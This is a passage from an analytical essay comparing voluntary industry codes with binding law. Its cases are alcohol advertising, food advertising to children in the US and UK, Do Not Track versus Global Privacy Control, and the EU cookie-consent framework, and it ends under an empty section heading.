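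The threshold is not very demanding, however. The 70% minimum matched the adult share of the US population in the 2000 census, and the industry raised it to 71.6% to match the 2010 census. *The Ad Code* (Saunders, 2026) attributes the current figure, 73.8%, to the 2020 census. An advertisement can therefore comply even if its audience has the same proportion of minors as the country. Noel and colleagues report that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising rose over time even as compliance with such thresholds improved.

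Japan's alcohol industry voluntarily keeps alcohol advertisements off television during certain hours, and *Patterns of alcohol and alcohol-flavoured non-alcoholic beverage advertisements* found no breaches on free-to-air channels. The guidelines say companies should treat alcohol-flavoured soft drinks like alcohol but specify no hours for them, and almost 30% of advertisements for these drinks ran during the restricted hours. This is what one would expect if companies follow the clauses that outsiders can check, though they may simply care less about the rules for soft drinks.

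### France's list of permitted content

France's Loi Évin of 1991 restricts the content of alcohol advertisements to a short list, which Noel and colleagues summarise as the producer's name, the brand name and related characteristics of the product. A French advertiser doesn't have to decide whether a beach party looks responsible, because beach parties aren't on the list. The law still requires some judgement, for example about whether a photograph of a smiling winemaker shows a characteristic of the wine.

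The law also bans alcohol advertising on television, and compliance is easy to check. One study in the review looked for televised alcohol advertisements in eight countries, including France, and found none in the countries with the strictest restrictions. In the other countries, 86% of the advertisements broke the industry's own international principles.

The law's effect on drinking is harder to establish, because French consumption had been falling for decades before 1991. *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*, a review linked to the International Agency for Research on Cancer, found no informative studies of comprehensive advertising bans. It did find that Norway's 1975 ban, which covered all media for drinks above 2.5% alcohol, was associated with a 7.1% fall in consumption.

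The French parliament has since loosened the Loi Évin. It allowed online alcohol advertising in 2009, and in 2016 it stopped counting certain material about wine regions and their heritage as advertising. The law's precise wording did not protect it from pressure to weaken it, but parliament had to make the changes in public.

Enforcement seems patchy. Noel and Babor cite an industry body's count of 249 advertisements that broke the rules in 15 European countries in 2006, of which 103 broke the Loi Évin. Only 50 of the 249 drew a complaint, and 15 complaints succeeded. Without the total number of French advertisements, it's unclear how often companies ignored the law. The law's list of permitted content may also make breaches easier to spot.

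### Why the codes never became American law

The industry argues that a statute would add little. In a release announcing its 2025 code, the Distilled Spirits Council says its members have complied with every decision of its review board. This doesn't show that they always comply with the code, because the board considers only advertisements that people complain about. The board can act quickly, though. It tries to start deliberating on complaints about members within a week, and an advertiser that fixes a problem within three business days of an informal complaint avoids a formal case. The FTC also considers self-regulation faster, more flexible and cheaper for the government than regulation.

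Companies use the codes to argue against new laws. Saunders, counsel to the Beer Institute, writes that self-regulation makes sense "to avoid unnecessary laws or rules". *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?*, a systematic review of lobbying, lists the claim that self-regulation works among the industry's arguments and finds strong evidence against the claim that it works better than formal regulation. The FTC's continued support for self-regulation is some evidence that the codes displace regulation, because a government agency has cited them as a reason to leave the matter with the industry. But the improvements the FTC praised were mainly higher audience thresholds, audits and complaint procedures, so the more precise parts of the codes seem to have been at least as persuasive as the word "responsible".

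Free-speech law is a competing explanation, and the FTC cites the First Amendment's protection of advertising. Governments in the US can generally restrict truthful advertising for a legal product only if they show that the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. In 1996 the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices. In 2001 it struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor advertising for cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, even though the rule was precise and meant to protect children. An alcohol code might therefore have been no easier to turn into law even if every clause had contained a testable criterion.

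The First Amendment does not protect deceptive advertising, and the FTC has used its legal powers against it. In 2009 the agency settled a case against Constellation Brands, which it accused of falsely suggesting that a caffeinated schnapps would keep drinkers alert. Evidence can show whether a drink keeps people alert, but not whether an advertisement is in good taste.

Free-speech law can't fully explain the industry's reliance on codes, because Australia, Ireland, Japan and Britain have used similar ones without a First Amendment. Lobbying could explain the pattern in all of these countries, whether or not the wording is vague. Voluntary promises also don't always prevent legislation. Britain legislated on food advertising to children after years of company pledges.

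## Food advertising to children, from company pledges to UK law

Large food companies responded to concern about childhood obesity by making promises about their advertising, much as drinks companies had done over alcohol. In the United States they formed the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI), run by the Council of Better Business Bureaus, and their pledges took effect from 2007. Members promised to use advertising aimed at children under 12 to promote healthier, or "better-for-you", foods. Eleven companies launched a similar EU Pledge in December 2007.

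At first neither scheme had a common definition of healthier food or of a child audience, so each company wrote its own. The CFBAI checked whether members kept their pledges, and its main sanction was expulsion. Many of the definitions contained numbers, so outsiders could often tell whether a company had kept its pledge. But the phrase "better-for-you" did not show them how much the company had promised.

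### One packet of sweets under two definitions

Suppose a company sells fruit-flavoured chews in 28-gram packs, each with 100 calories, no fat and 15 grams of added sugar. WGBH's *Promises, promises* (2015) reports that Kellogg's pledged to advertise a food to children only if a serving had no more than 12 grams of added sugar, 2 grams of saturated fat and 200 calories. The chews have too much sugar, so under Kellogg's definition the company can't advertise them to children.

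Other members' standards were easier to meet. In a comment to the FTC, the Council of Better Business Bureaus (2011) acknowledged that a product could qualify solely because it came in a 100-calorie pack or had at least 25% less sodium than the usual version. A company with the 100-calorie rule could advertise the chews as a healthier choice. The maker could also meet Kellogg's limits by shrinking the pack to 21 grams, which cuts the sugar to about 11 grams without changing the recipe.

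The definition of a child audience mattered as much. The EU Pledge originally covered programmes where under-12s made up at least half the audience, and lowered the threshold to 35% from 2012. That change brought in cartoons whose audience was 40% under-12s. But a percentage threshold doesn't account for the number of children watching. If 8 million people watch a family talent show and 20% of them are under 12, an advertisement reaches 1.6 million children without being covered by the pledge. An advertisement during a cartoon with 200,000 viewers, 80% of them under 12, is covered even though it reaches only 160,000 children.

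### The federal proposal of 2011

The US government tried to replace this patchwork with common standards. In a 2009 spending act, Congress had asked for a report on food marketed to children, and four federal agencies, including the FTC, formed a working group to write it. They published tentative nutrition standards in December 2009 and a fuller proposal in April 2011. The proposal covered teenagers as well as younger children, and its definition of marketing included some cartoon characters on packaging. Companies would have been free to ignore the proposal, because the agencies meant it as a guide for self-regulation.

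On 14 July 2011 the Council rejected the proposal and offered its own. From the end of 2013, all CFBAI members would use the same nutrition criteria for ten categories of food, with limits on calories, saturated fat, sodium and sugar in every category. Foods would no longer qualify for advertising to children just because they came in 100-calorie packs or had "25% less sodium". The agencies had invited "viable alternatives", and the Council used that phrase for its criteria. *Industry Unveils New Marketing-to-Kids Standards*, an article in the trade publication MediaPost, also describes the criteria as clearly intended to be an alternative to the federal proposal. In December 2011 Congress barred the FTC from spending money to finish the report unless the agencies first weighed its costs against its benefits, and the agencies never published a final version.

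This looks like displacement, and some evidence supports that reading. The industry submitted its alternative in writing to the officials making the decision before anyone knew the outcome. But the condition Congress imposed was about costs, and the industry had also been complaining about costs and feasibility. Lobbying on those grounds might have stopped the proposal even if the CFBAI had offered nothing. A statement from a member of Congress giving the new criteria as the reason for the condition would be stronger evidence.

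Both sets of nutrition criteria were full of numbers, so vague wording can't explain the outcome here. The Council argued that its own criteria were easier to check. An outsider could compare most products with the industry's limits by reading the label. The federal limits excluded some nutrients that occur naturally in ingredients, so checking many products would require the company's secret recipe. The Council also complained that the agencies' definitions of marketing were "vague and over broad". These objections are reasonable, but they came from an organisation whose members would have had to meet much stricter limits.

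The threat of federal standards may also have improved the industry's own standards. Baking Business' *Marketing standards to children proposed* gives the CFBAI's estimate that one in three products then advertised to children failed the new criteria, so companies would have to change the recipes or stop advertising them. The Council said the main reason for the review was a forthcoming update to the government's dietary guidelines. But by July 2011 its members had worked on the criteria for only a year, so they began after the agencies published their tentative standards. That timing fits Maxwell and colleagues' model, in which an industry under threat does just enough to make outside rules seem unnecessary.

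### Full compliance and little improvement

Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015), in *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, compared food advertisements in children's programmes on the most popular US channels before and after the pledges. They found that participating companies had kept their promises completely, but that 80.5% of the foods advertised in 2013 were in the poorest nutritional category, compared with 79.4% in 2007. They attribute this to the companies' weak standards and to the many firms advertising to children that had never joined.

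The CFBAI's director, Elaine Kolish, told WGBH that foods advertised to children were "healthier than ever". She could also be right, because a broad category can hide improvements such as a cereal going from 14 grams of sugar to 11. The stricter, uniform criteria took effect only at the end of 2013, so Kunkel and colleagues' figures reflect the definitions that companies had written for themselves and can't show whether the new criteria worked.

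Other researchers compared 354 food commercials from US children's television with the abandoned federal proposal. Only 1.4% met the proposal in full. Sugar was the main obstacle, since 20% of the commercials met the sugar limit while 68% met the sodium limit. Critics can cite the 1.4% as proof of how little the industry had promised, and the industry can cite it as proof that the federal limits were unrealistic.

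The same conflict appears in other countries. Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein (2013) systematically reviewed limits on food advertising to children. They reported that peer-reviewed studies still found high levels of advertising for less healthy foods, while industry-sponsored reports found very high compliance with voluntary codes. Differences in the criteria made the pledges hard to assess independently.

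The two kinds of study can both be accurate. Suppose a child sees 100 food advertisements in a month:

| Advertisements the child sees | Number | Covered by the pledge? | Fail an outside nutrition standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| From companies that never joined | 30 | No | 30 |
| From members, during family programmes | 40 | No | 30 |
| From members, during children's programmes | 30 | Yes, and all meet the companies' criteria | 20 |

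An industry monitor checks the last 30 and reports 100% compliance. An academic checks all 100 ads and reports that 80% are for unhealthy food. Funding might still bias the research, but these figures would differ even if both researchers were scrupulous.

### Britain's nutrient score

In Britain, by contrast, a government agency wrote the definition of unhealthy food. The Nutrient Profiling Model gives a food up to ten points each for energy, saturated fat, sugar and salt, then subtracts points for fibre, protein and fruit, vegetables and nuts. Food Active's *Protecting children or protecting profits* explains the general scheme, and The Grocer's *With just weeks to go till the HFSS ad ban* gives the threshold for food as 4 points. (HFSS stands for "high in fat, salt or sugar".) The chews get 4 points for energy and 10 for sugar, with nothing to subtract, so they score 14 and fail. A smaller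 pack wouldn't change the score, because the model scores every food per 100 grams.

According to *Breakfast cereal industry pledges to self-regulate advertising to youth*, the average American child saw 757 cereal advertisements in 2007, when the US pledges began, 98% of them for cereals that companies could not have advertised to children in Britain.

From 2007 the British codes banned advertisements for high-scoring products around children's television programmes, and later in other media where children made up a large enough share of the audience. These rules still didn't cover the family talent show, because most of its viewers were adults. In 2018 the government proposed banning television advertisements for high-scoring foods before 9pm, regardless of who was watching, and in 2020 ministers added a plan to ban them online at all hours.

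Parliament passed the restrictions in April 2022 as part of the Health and Care Act, and they took effect on 5 January 2026. Bone, Beloe and colleagues count eight consultations and four delays before then in *Mind the gaps*, their report for the innovation foundation Nesta. They also describe how the scope narrowed. In 2021, after feedback from industry, the government exempted companies' own websites, unpaid social media posts and marketing emails. The final rules also exempt outdoor advertising, and they apply only to large businesses and only to 13 categories of food and drink.

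### The argument over "brand"

The later argument was almost entirely about the word "identifiable", rather than whether a food was unhealthy. The Act restricts advertisements for an identifiable less healthy product, meaning one that people in the UK could reasonably be expected to recognise as the thing advertised. It is unclear whether this covers an advertisement that shows a chocolate company's logo but no chocolate.

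Ofcom, the communications regulator, is legally responsible for the restrictions, but it appointed the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, to apply them day to day. Industry committees write the ASA's codes. Their first draft guidance was fairly relaxed, but after consulting and taking legal advice, even these industry committees adopted what RPC's *ASA gets tougher on brand advertising for “less healthy” food and drink* (2025) describes as a more "circumspect" approach. Under this approach, an advertisement might break the rules without showing any product, for example if people associated the brand almost entirely with unhealthy food.

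After advertisers objected, the public health minister announced an explicit exemption for brand advertising in May 2025 and moved the start date from October 2025 to January 2026 to allow time to introduce it (Dalton, 2025, *Childhood Obesity*). She said the exemption clarified what Parliament had understood when it passed the Act. The Obesity Health Alliance, a coalition of health organisations, replied that the Act had never explicitly excluded brand advertising.

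The exemption, which Mondaq's *Less healthy food advertising restrictions* summarises, covers any advertisement that promotes a brand, including the brand of a range of products, subject to three limits:

- It must not depict a specific less healthy product, although it may use a product's name or logo if the name existed before 16 July 2025.
- It must not promote a brand that shares its name with a specific less healthy product, again unless the name is older than that date.
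- It must not include a realistic image of food that looks the same as a specific less healthy product.

The cut-off date stops companies from inventing a "brand" for each new chocolate bar, but protects names such as Mars that already refer to both a brand and a bar. Campaigners also objected to the words "range of products". The Obesity Health Alliance (2025) said the government had never consulted on so broad a definition, which lets Cadbury advertise Dairy Milk as a range. The UK government said that the exemption did not weaken the policy.

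A vague word in a binding law thus had the opposite effect from a vague word in a pledge. Companies wanted a definition of "identifiable" because an official interpreter could read the word more strictly than they liked. They got one because they could persuade ministers. Lobbying is the obvious explanation, and Bone and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2010 and 2023 ministers met food businesses and their trade bodies about 40 times as often as food charities and public-interest groups. There is little sign that earlier promises to advertise responsibly persuaded ministers.

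### A cartoon sweet and a real chocolate egg

The ASA published its first four rulings in April 2026. Its chief executive explained them in the ASA's *From principle to practice* (2026). Later rulings dealt with harder cases.

| Advertisement | Ruling | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Menu items from German Doner Kebab | Allowed | The items were not "less healthy" under the government's model |
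| A boy taking a chocolate doughnut in an airport lounge, for a travel company | Allowed | The doughnut was incidental, so the advertisement was not for it |
| Foods from the supermarket Iceland, including particular sweets | Breach | The sweets were "identifiable" |
| A realistic Thorntons chocolate egg | Allowed | Viewers could not identify it as a "specific" product |
| Two cartoon M&M's characters | Breach | One character depicted a "specific" product |

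The M&M's case, brought by the campaign group Bite Back, shows how fine the distinctions have become. According to the ASA's *Mars Wrigley Confectionery UK Ltd*, the Instagram advertisement showed a round green character and an oval yellow one, but no packaging or sweets. Mars argued that both characters were mascots for the whole brand. The ASA agreed about the green one, because M&M's come in several round varieties. But it found that the yellow one made the advertisement a depiction of Peanut M&M's, because they are the only oval variety and their packs are the same yellow. Mars had to stop using the advertisement.

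Thorntons, however, was allowed to show what looked like a real chocolate egg. Asian Trader's *ASA rejects complaint over Thorntons chocolate egg ad* reports that the company's Easter range had seven different eggs, and the ASA found that the image did not identify any one of them. A second oval variety of M&M's would probably have helped Mars in the same way. The ASA's reading of the regulations may be correct, but it has little to do with whether an advertisement makes a child want chocolate.

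The nutrient score is much easier to apply consistently, although people can't reliably judge it by looking at a product. The ASA's chief executive says many complainants wrongly assume that the advertised product counts as less healthy, partly because companies have changed recipes to get below the threshold. The government has since updated the scoring model and consulted on applying the new version to advertising, which could bring some of those products back under the restrictions.

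Companies are still testing the limits of the rules. On 25 November, *Lindt, Tony's Chocolonely fall foul of UK ad rules* (Bhowmik, 2026) reported bans on advertisements by two chocolate makers. In December, Business Quarter's *ASA ruling exposes interactive advertising risks* (2026) described a ruling against a cashback promotion for KIND snacks, which concerned product information that appears after a customer interacts with an advertisement. Losing such a case can have few immediate consequences. The ruling against Mars required it to withdraw the advertisement and avoid repeating the breach, much like a ruling under the American alcohol codes. Unlike under those codes, however, Ofcom can impose fines if the ASA refers a case to it.

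### What happened to the advertising

When the restrictions were last delayed, advertisers and broadcasters agreed to follow them from October 2025, three months before they became law. This was an unplanned test of a precise voluntary promise. A House of Lords committee judged the commitment unenforceable (Taylor Wessing, *HFSS promotion, placement and advertising*, 2025) and expected voluntary compliance to be ineffective (Food Manufacture, *Lords Committee slams delay to junk food ad ban*, 2025).

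Companies did change their advertising, at least on television. *LHF advertising after the watershed*, an analysis by the media consultancy Ebiquity, compares the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. Advertising on traditional television fell by 61% for confectionery and snacks and by 72% for frozen food, but by only 7% overall. Five of the 12 confectionery and snack brands that had advertised most heavily on traditional television stopped advertising there altogether.

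The fall in television advertising had causes besides the companies' promise. The law was about to take effect, the companies had agreed to its terms instead of writing their own, and broadcasters planned to charge 30% to 50% more for campaigns that ran only after 9pm. Children's exposure to marketing for unhealthy food may also have fallen by less than the television advertising did. One chocolate company kept its daytime slot by removing the chocolate from its advertisement, and soft-drink companies advertised sugar-free versions during the day and sugary ones after 9pm.

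Bone and colleagues estimate that the restrictions directly affect 8% of British spending on food and drink advertising. They expect companies to move most of that money to billboards, other exempt media or brand advertising, so that the restrictions would really affect only about 1%. In 2021, the government predicted that advertisers would move 81% of the money they withdrew from television and the internet, which alone would reduce the 8% to about 1.5%. Bone and colleagues estimate that the restrictions would affect up to 33% of spending if they also covered outdoor advertising, unhealthy brands and ranges, and unhealthy foods outside the 13 categories.

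These are forecasts about money, and the effect on diets is even less certain. Dalton said in *Less Healthy Food and Drink* in September 2025 that the policy would remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from British children's diets. That is about 500 calories a year for each of roughly 14 million children, or less than 1.5 a day.

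## Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control and US privacy promises

American websites that track their visitors were at first bound by little more than their own promises, whereas British food advertisers ended up subject to a statute. US federal privacy laws cover particular sectors, such as health care and banking, and leave most websites to an approach called notice and choice. A company publishes a privacy policy explaining what it does with people's data (notice), and people who object can opt out, if the company lets them, or go elsewhere (choice).

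### How a privacy promise becomes enforceable

A privacy policy has some legal force because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once the company publishes it, as long as the promise is specific enough to be false.

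In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million, without admitting liability, to settle FTC allegations that it had broken a privacy promise to users of Apple's Safari browser. Google had told them they didn't need to opt out of one of its advertising cookies (small files that let a company recognise a browser when it returns), because Safari's default settings had the same effect. The FTC alleged that Google then got around those settings and placed the cookies anyway. Because the promise concerned a particular cookie in a particular browser, an investigator could test it by opening Safari and looking for the cookie. If Google had promised only to "respect your privacy", it could have argued that advertising cookies were consistent with that promise.

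Even then, the FTC could fine Google only because an earlier case, about the social network Buzz, had put the company under an order not to misrepresent users' control over their data. A company that deceives people for the first time usually gets such an order but no fine.

The FTC sometimes enforces vaguer promises. It sued the hotel group Wyndham, which had promised "industry standard practices" for protecting guests' data, after hackers broke in three times. Wyndham settled in 2015. But the FTC could point to failures that hardly anyone would call standard practice, such as storing card numbers in readable text.

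Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because they can't break promises they never made. This incentive was the main weakness of Do Not Track.

### The White House pledge of 2012

Advertising companies can track people across the web because their code runs on many sites. Opting out company by company is tedious, so FTC staff called for a single "Do Not Track" mechanism in *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change* (2010). They thought the most practical version would be a lasting browser setting, according to the press release quoted in Schneier on Security's *FTC Privacy Report* (2010). They left open whether it should come from legislation or self-regulation, as Mondaq noted at the time.

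When Do Not Track is switched on, the browser adds one line, "DNT: 1", to every request it sends for a page, image or advertisement. The line has no effect unless the company receiving it decides to act on it. According to LWN, Microsoft and Apple added the setting to their browsers in spring 2011, and Google added it in November 2012.

On 23 February 2012 the advertising industry appeared to agree to honour Do Not Track requests. According to the White House's *We Can’t Wait*, companies delivering nearly 90% of behavioural advertisements had "agreed to comply when consumers choose to control online tracking", and the FTC would be able to enforce the commitment. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, quoted another White House statement that said the companies were committing to use W3C's Do Not Track technology (W3C, 2012).

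The agreement lasted less than a day. Early the next morning Ed Felten, then the FTC's chief technologist, told the W3C's working group on tracking that the industry was now "committed to the success of the DNT technology". A few hours later Zaneis (2012), general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau and a board member of the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), replied with what the industry had not promised. The DAA, the coalition that had made the pledge, had not agreed to adopt any W3C standard that differed from its own principles, to cover the sites people choose to visit, or to offer a one-click Do Not Track button. It had agreed to add a browser setting to its existing opt-out programme.

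This is unusually good evidence that two parties had agreed on the wording but not on its meaning, because neither had time to change its mind and Zaneis wrote before anyone had accused the industry of breaking the pledge.

The DAA's own text of the pledge was more precise than the White House's summary, and much narrower. Mastria (2013), the DAA's managing director, read it to a Senate committee in *A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards*. The pledge applied only if the user had actively chosen the browser setting and the browser had explained its effect, including that companies might still collect some data. Companies could still collect data for purposes including security, market research and product development.

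The DAA soon invoked both conditions. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, the DAA said the signal did not represent users' choices. Mozilla's Firefox offered a box labelled "Tell websites I do not want to be tracked", and the DAA objected that Firefox didn't warn users that some collection would continue. The objection to Microsoft was reasonable, since the W3C's final specification also required a deliberate choice. But together the conditions let the DAA reject signals from two major browsers and still say it had kept its pledge.

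Mastria also used the DAA's programme to argue against the Do-Not-Track Online Act, which the committee's chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, had introduced. He testified that the programme already met the bill's goals and that legislation could stifle innovation. This is some evidence of displacement, since the bill was still pending and never passed. However, Congress still didn't pass it after the pledge had visibly failed, so the bill probably faced other obstacles.

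### Two years on the meaning of "tracking"

The W3C's working group opened an issue headed "What is the definition of tracking?" on 21 September 2011 (W3C, *ISSUE-5*, 2011). Its chairs settled the question 27 months later, in December 2013.

One draft defined tracking as keeping or using, after an interaction ended, any records that could be linked to a person or device. An online shop that remembered a customer's last visit would have been tracking that customer. Fielding, who co-edited the specification, called this definition "overly broad". The chairs chose a narrower one. It covers both collecting data about someone's activity across different contexts and keeping, using or sharing data outside the context it came from. A context is a set of sites under the same control.

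Suppose Ana switches on Do Not Track, looks at running shoes in an online shop and then reads a newspaper's website. One advertising company has code on both sites, and Ana hasn't given it permission to track her.

| Use of data that still identifies Ana's browser | W3C's final text | Advertising industry's position, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop recommends other shoes on its own site | Allowed | Allowed |
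| The advertising company uses both visits to detect fraud | Allowed if reasonably necessary | Allowed |
| The advertising company uses both visits for market research | Not allowed | Allowed |
| The advertising company deletes the page addresses but keeps "interested in running" to target her | Not allowed | Allowed |
| The advertising company shows her the same shoes on the newspaper's site | Not allowed | Allowed |

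The last two rows reflect a proposal the DAA made in 2013. According to Perkins Coie (2013), companies would have kept fewer records of the specific pages people visited, but could have continued to record their presumed interests. The working group rejected the proposal in July. Computerworld reported that the group's chairs said the proposal would have let advertisers go on profiling people who had asked them not to.

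The DAA left the group in September. In the withdrawal letter, Mastria (2013) complained that after two years the group still hadn't defined "tracking", the harm it wanted to prevent or the effect of a user's choice. Some privacy advocates had also given up on the process by then. But the industry probably objected more to the W3C's attempt to prohibit practices that earned advertising companies money than to the missing definition. When the W3C invited comments on its chosen definition in 2014, the DAA urged it to abandon the whole effort, as Associations Now (2014) reported.

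The working group eventually produced a nearly decidable criterion. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) defines tracking and lists four purposes for which companies may still collect data: limiting how often someone sees an advertisement, billing, security and debugging. Applying the criterion still takes some judgement, because collection for these purposes must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate". Almost nobody adopted the rules, and the group closed in January 2019. The companion specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), attributes the closure to insufficient deployment.

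California had meanwhile passed a law about Do Not Track, but Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* that it required sites only to say whether they complied with the signal. A site could satisfy the law by announcing that it ignored Do Not Track, which gave users notice but little choice.

### Almost the same signal, with a law behind it

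Privacy groups and web developers launched Global Privacy Control (GPC) in 2020. It works in nearly the same way as Do Not Track, with the browser adding one line to each request.

| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control in California |
|---|---|---|
| Line the browser sends | DNT: 1 | Sec-GPC: 1 |
| What it asks | Do not track me | Do not sell my data or share it for advertising based on my activity across sites |
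| Who defined the key terms | A standards group that included the advertising industry | The state legislature and voters |
| What a site must do | Say whether it complies | Treat the signal as a valid opt-out |
| Who can act against a site that ignores it | The FTC, if the site promised to comply | The state attorney general and a privacy agency |
| Likely cost of ignoring it | Usually nothing | A fine and compulsory changes to the site |

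The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gives residents the right to stop businesses from selling their personal information, and voters extended that right in 2020 to cover sharing. Under the regulations, which appear with proposed changes in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a business must honour a browser's opt-out signal even if it conflicts with the visitor's settings on that site, and can't require the visitor to fill in a form first. The browser's maker must make clear that the signal is meant as an opt-out. This resembles one of the DAA's conditions, but a public notice is enough to satisfy the regulations.

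The statute's terms leave some room for interpretation. A "sale" means transferring data for money "or other valuable consideration". The cosmetics retailer Sephora let other companies put trackers on its website, and the California Attorney General treated this as a sale. The state notified Sephora in June 2021 and gave it 30 days to fix the problem, according to Mintz. In August 2022 Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million, disclose that it sold data and honour GPC. This was the first public penalty under the Act, as Hogan Lovells' *California Attorney General settles with Sephora in first CCPA fine* notes.

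The Sephora settlement is not a court ruling, so another company could still contest the attorney general's reading of "sale". *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, therefore overstates the result when it treats the settlement as having established that ignoring GPC breaks the law. But contesting the reading would be expensive, because a company would have to fight in court, as Sephora would have had to. The DAA could reject readings of "Do Not Track" that it disliked without that expense.

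Enforcement has grown since then, especially in November 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, fined the car rental company Hertz $1.55 million for failing to process opt-out signals and for other breaches. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) also describes an order that bars the clothing retailer Filson from sharing data about visitors' devices with advertising technology companies until Filson can certify that it complies. Filson paid only $217,987 because it could not afford a fine of several million dollars.

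The vehicle maker Polaris paid $910,986 that month, partly for ignoring browser signals. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reports that investigators clicked "Decline All" on Polaris's site and saw a Meta tracker run anyway. FedEx agreed to pay $2.975 million over sharing visitors' data with advertisers, but Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* describes the allegations as a failure to offer notice or an opt-out and doesn't mention browser signals.

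These sums are small for large companies. Hertz's revenue was about $9 billion in 2024, so its fine equals roughly an hour and a half of sales. The required changes may cost more, since Hertz must now test its opt-outs every quarter and keep an inventory of its trackers.

### How many websites comply

Compliance has improved but is still poor. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) examined the 25,000 most popular websites and found that 235 honoured GPC in November 2022 and 715 in January 2023, when the amended law took effect. By November 2023 the number had reached only 814. The amended law also let sites drop their "Do Not Sell" links if they honoured the signal, but most sites that removed the links in this period offered no opt-out.

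Hausladen and colleagues sent the Global Privacy Control signal to 11,708 sites and checked whether each site changed its "privacy strings", short codes that tell advertising companies whether a visitor has opted out. In April 2024, about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data used at least one of these codes, and 45% of that third passed the test, about the same percentage as four months earlier. The sites that passed were therefore about 15% of all those that appeared to sell or share data, although some of the rest may have honoured the signal in ways the researchers couldn't detect.

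A 2026 audit by webXray also found thousands of sites ignoring GPC, PYMNTS reported. The company sells its auditing tool to lawyers who sue over such violations, so it has a commercial interest in finding them, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes.

### What changed besides the definition

GPC has probably gained ground where Do Not Track failed because of the statute, the regulators and the penalties. The technology barely changed, and a clear definition alone can't explain the difference, because the W3C had a usable definition of tracking for five years and sites still didn't adopt its rules. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes Do Not Track's failure to its dependence on self-regulation, and notes that attorneys general in California, Colorado and Connecticut have taken action to enforce GPC.

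California's privacy law didn't produce quick compliance by itself. It took effect in 2020, but Hausladen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 12% of sites respected GPC in August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement. Compliance rose sharply the following winter, after the first penalty and just as the amended law took effect, so it's hard to tell whether the penalty or the amendment mattered more.

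GPC is also narrower than Do Not Track was. It restricts selling and sharing data, so a company that collects data on its own sites and uses it there has little to lose by complying. In September 2026, a W3C reviewer complained that the signal closely follows American laws against selling or sharing data and fits European law less well (W3C, *WG New Spec*). Its narrow scope probably made GPC easier to enforce, and perhaps easier for the industry to tolerate.

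Another difference is that Californians can pass laws by ballot initiative, which doesn't exist at the federal level. The California legislature passed the 2018 Act quickly because campaigners had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version on the ballot, and voters approved the 2020 amendments directly. California might therefore have acted even if the industry had kept the DAA's pledge, and a federal privacy law might have stalled without any pledge at all.

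### Requiring browsers to offer the signal

Every major browser supported Do Not Track, but few websites did. California websites must honour GPC, but only some browsers, including Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo, have it built in. From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act requires every browser to offer an opt-out signal through a setting that a reasonable person can easily find, according to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act in October 2025, a year after vetoing a similar bill, according to TrueVault. Browser makers are not liable if websites ignore the signal, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 566*.

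The rules for websites are also becoming more specific. Since January 2026 sites have had to confirm to visitors that they honoured the signal, although *GPC Opt Out* (Grigsby, 2026) finds that many do so confusingly. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) proposed regulations that would name GPC and require sites to honour it before loading any tracker used to sell or share data. A site that loads the tracker first and processes the opt-out a second later would be in breach, and an investigator could show this from a log of the page load.

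## The European advertising industry's consent framework

In Europe, the law on tracking came first and the advertising industry then decided much of what it meant in practice, whereas California wrote rules for a browser signal after the industry's own promises had failed. The EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, requires websites to get consent before storing or reading anything on a visitor's device that the service doesn't strictly need. This requirement covers most advertising cookies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since 25 May 2018, set a stricter test for consent.

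### Four words to interpret

The GDPR requires consent to be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of what a person wants. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) sets out how regulators and courts have applied these words to cookie banners.

| Consent must be | What the banner has to do |
|---|---|
| Freely given | Let visitors refuse as easily as they accept |
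| Specific | Let visitors agree to one use of their data without agreeing to the others |
| Informed | Name every company that will use the data, and say what for |
| Unambiguous | Wait for a clear action such as a click, because scrolling on doesn't count |

Parts of the test were clear from the start. For example, the GDPR's explanatory text rules out pre-ticked boxes. Other parts are still in dispute, such as whether the "reject" button has to be on the same screen as "accept". In Kaplow's terms, the four words are a standard, and courts would eventually define them, but websites needed banners by May 2018.

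IAB Europe, the trade association for online advertising, published the Transparency and Consent Framework a month before the GDPR deadline. Lewis Silkin (2025) describes it as a voluntary standard. The GDPR did not tell the industry to define consent, so the industry did this by default, whereas California's SB 53 explicitly makes AI companies follow safety rules they wrote themselves. The earliest national guidelines on cookie banners listed in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) date from 2019, and Germany's and Belgium's came out in 2022 and 2023.

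### From a click to an auction

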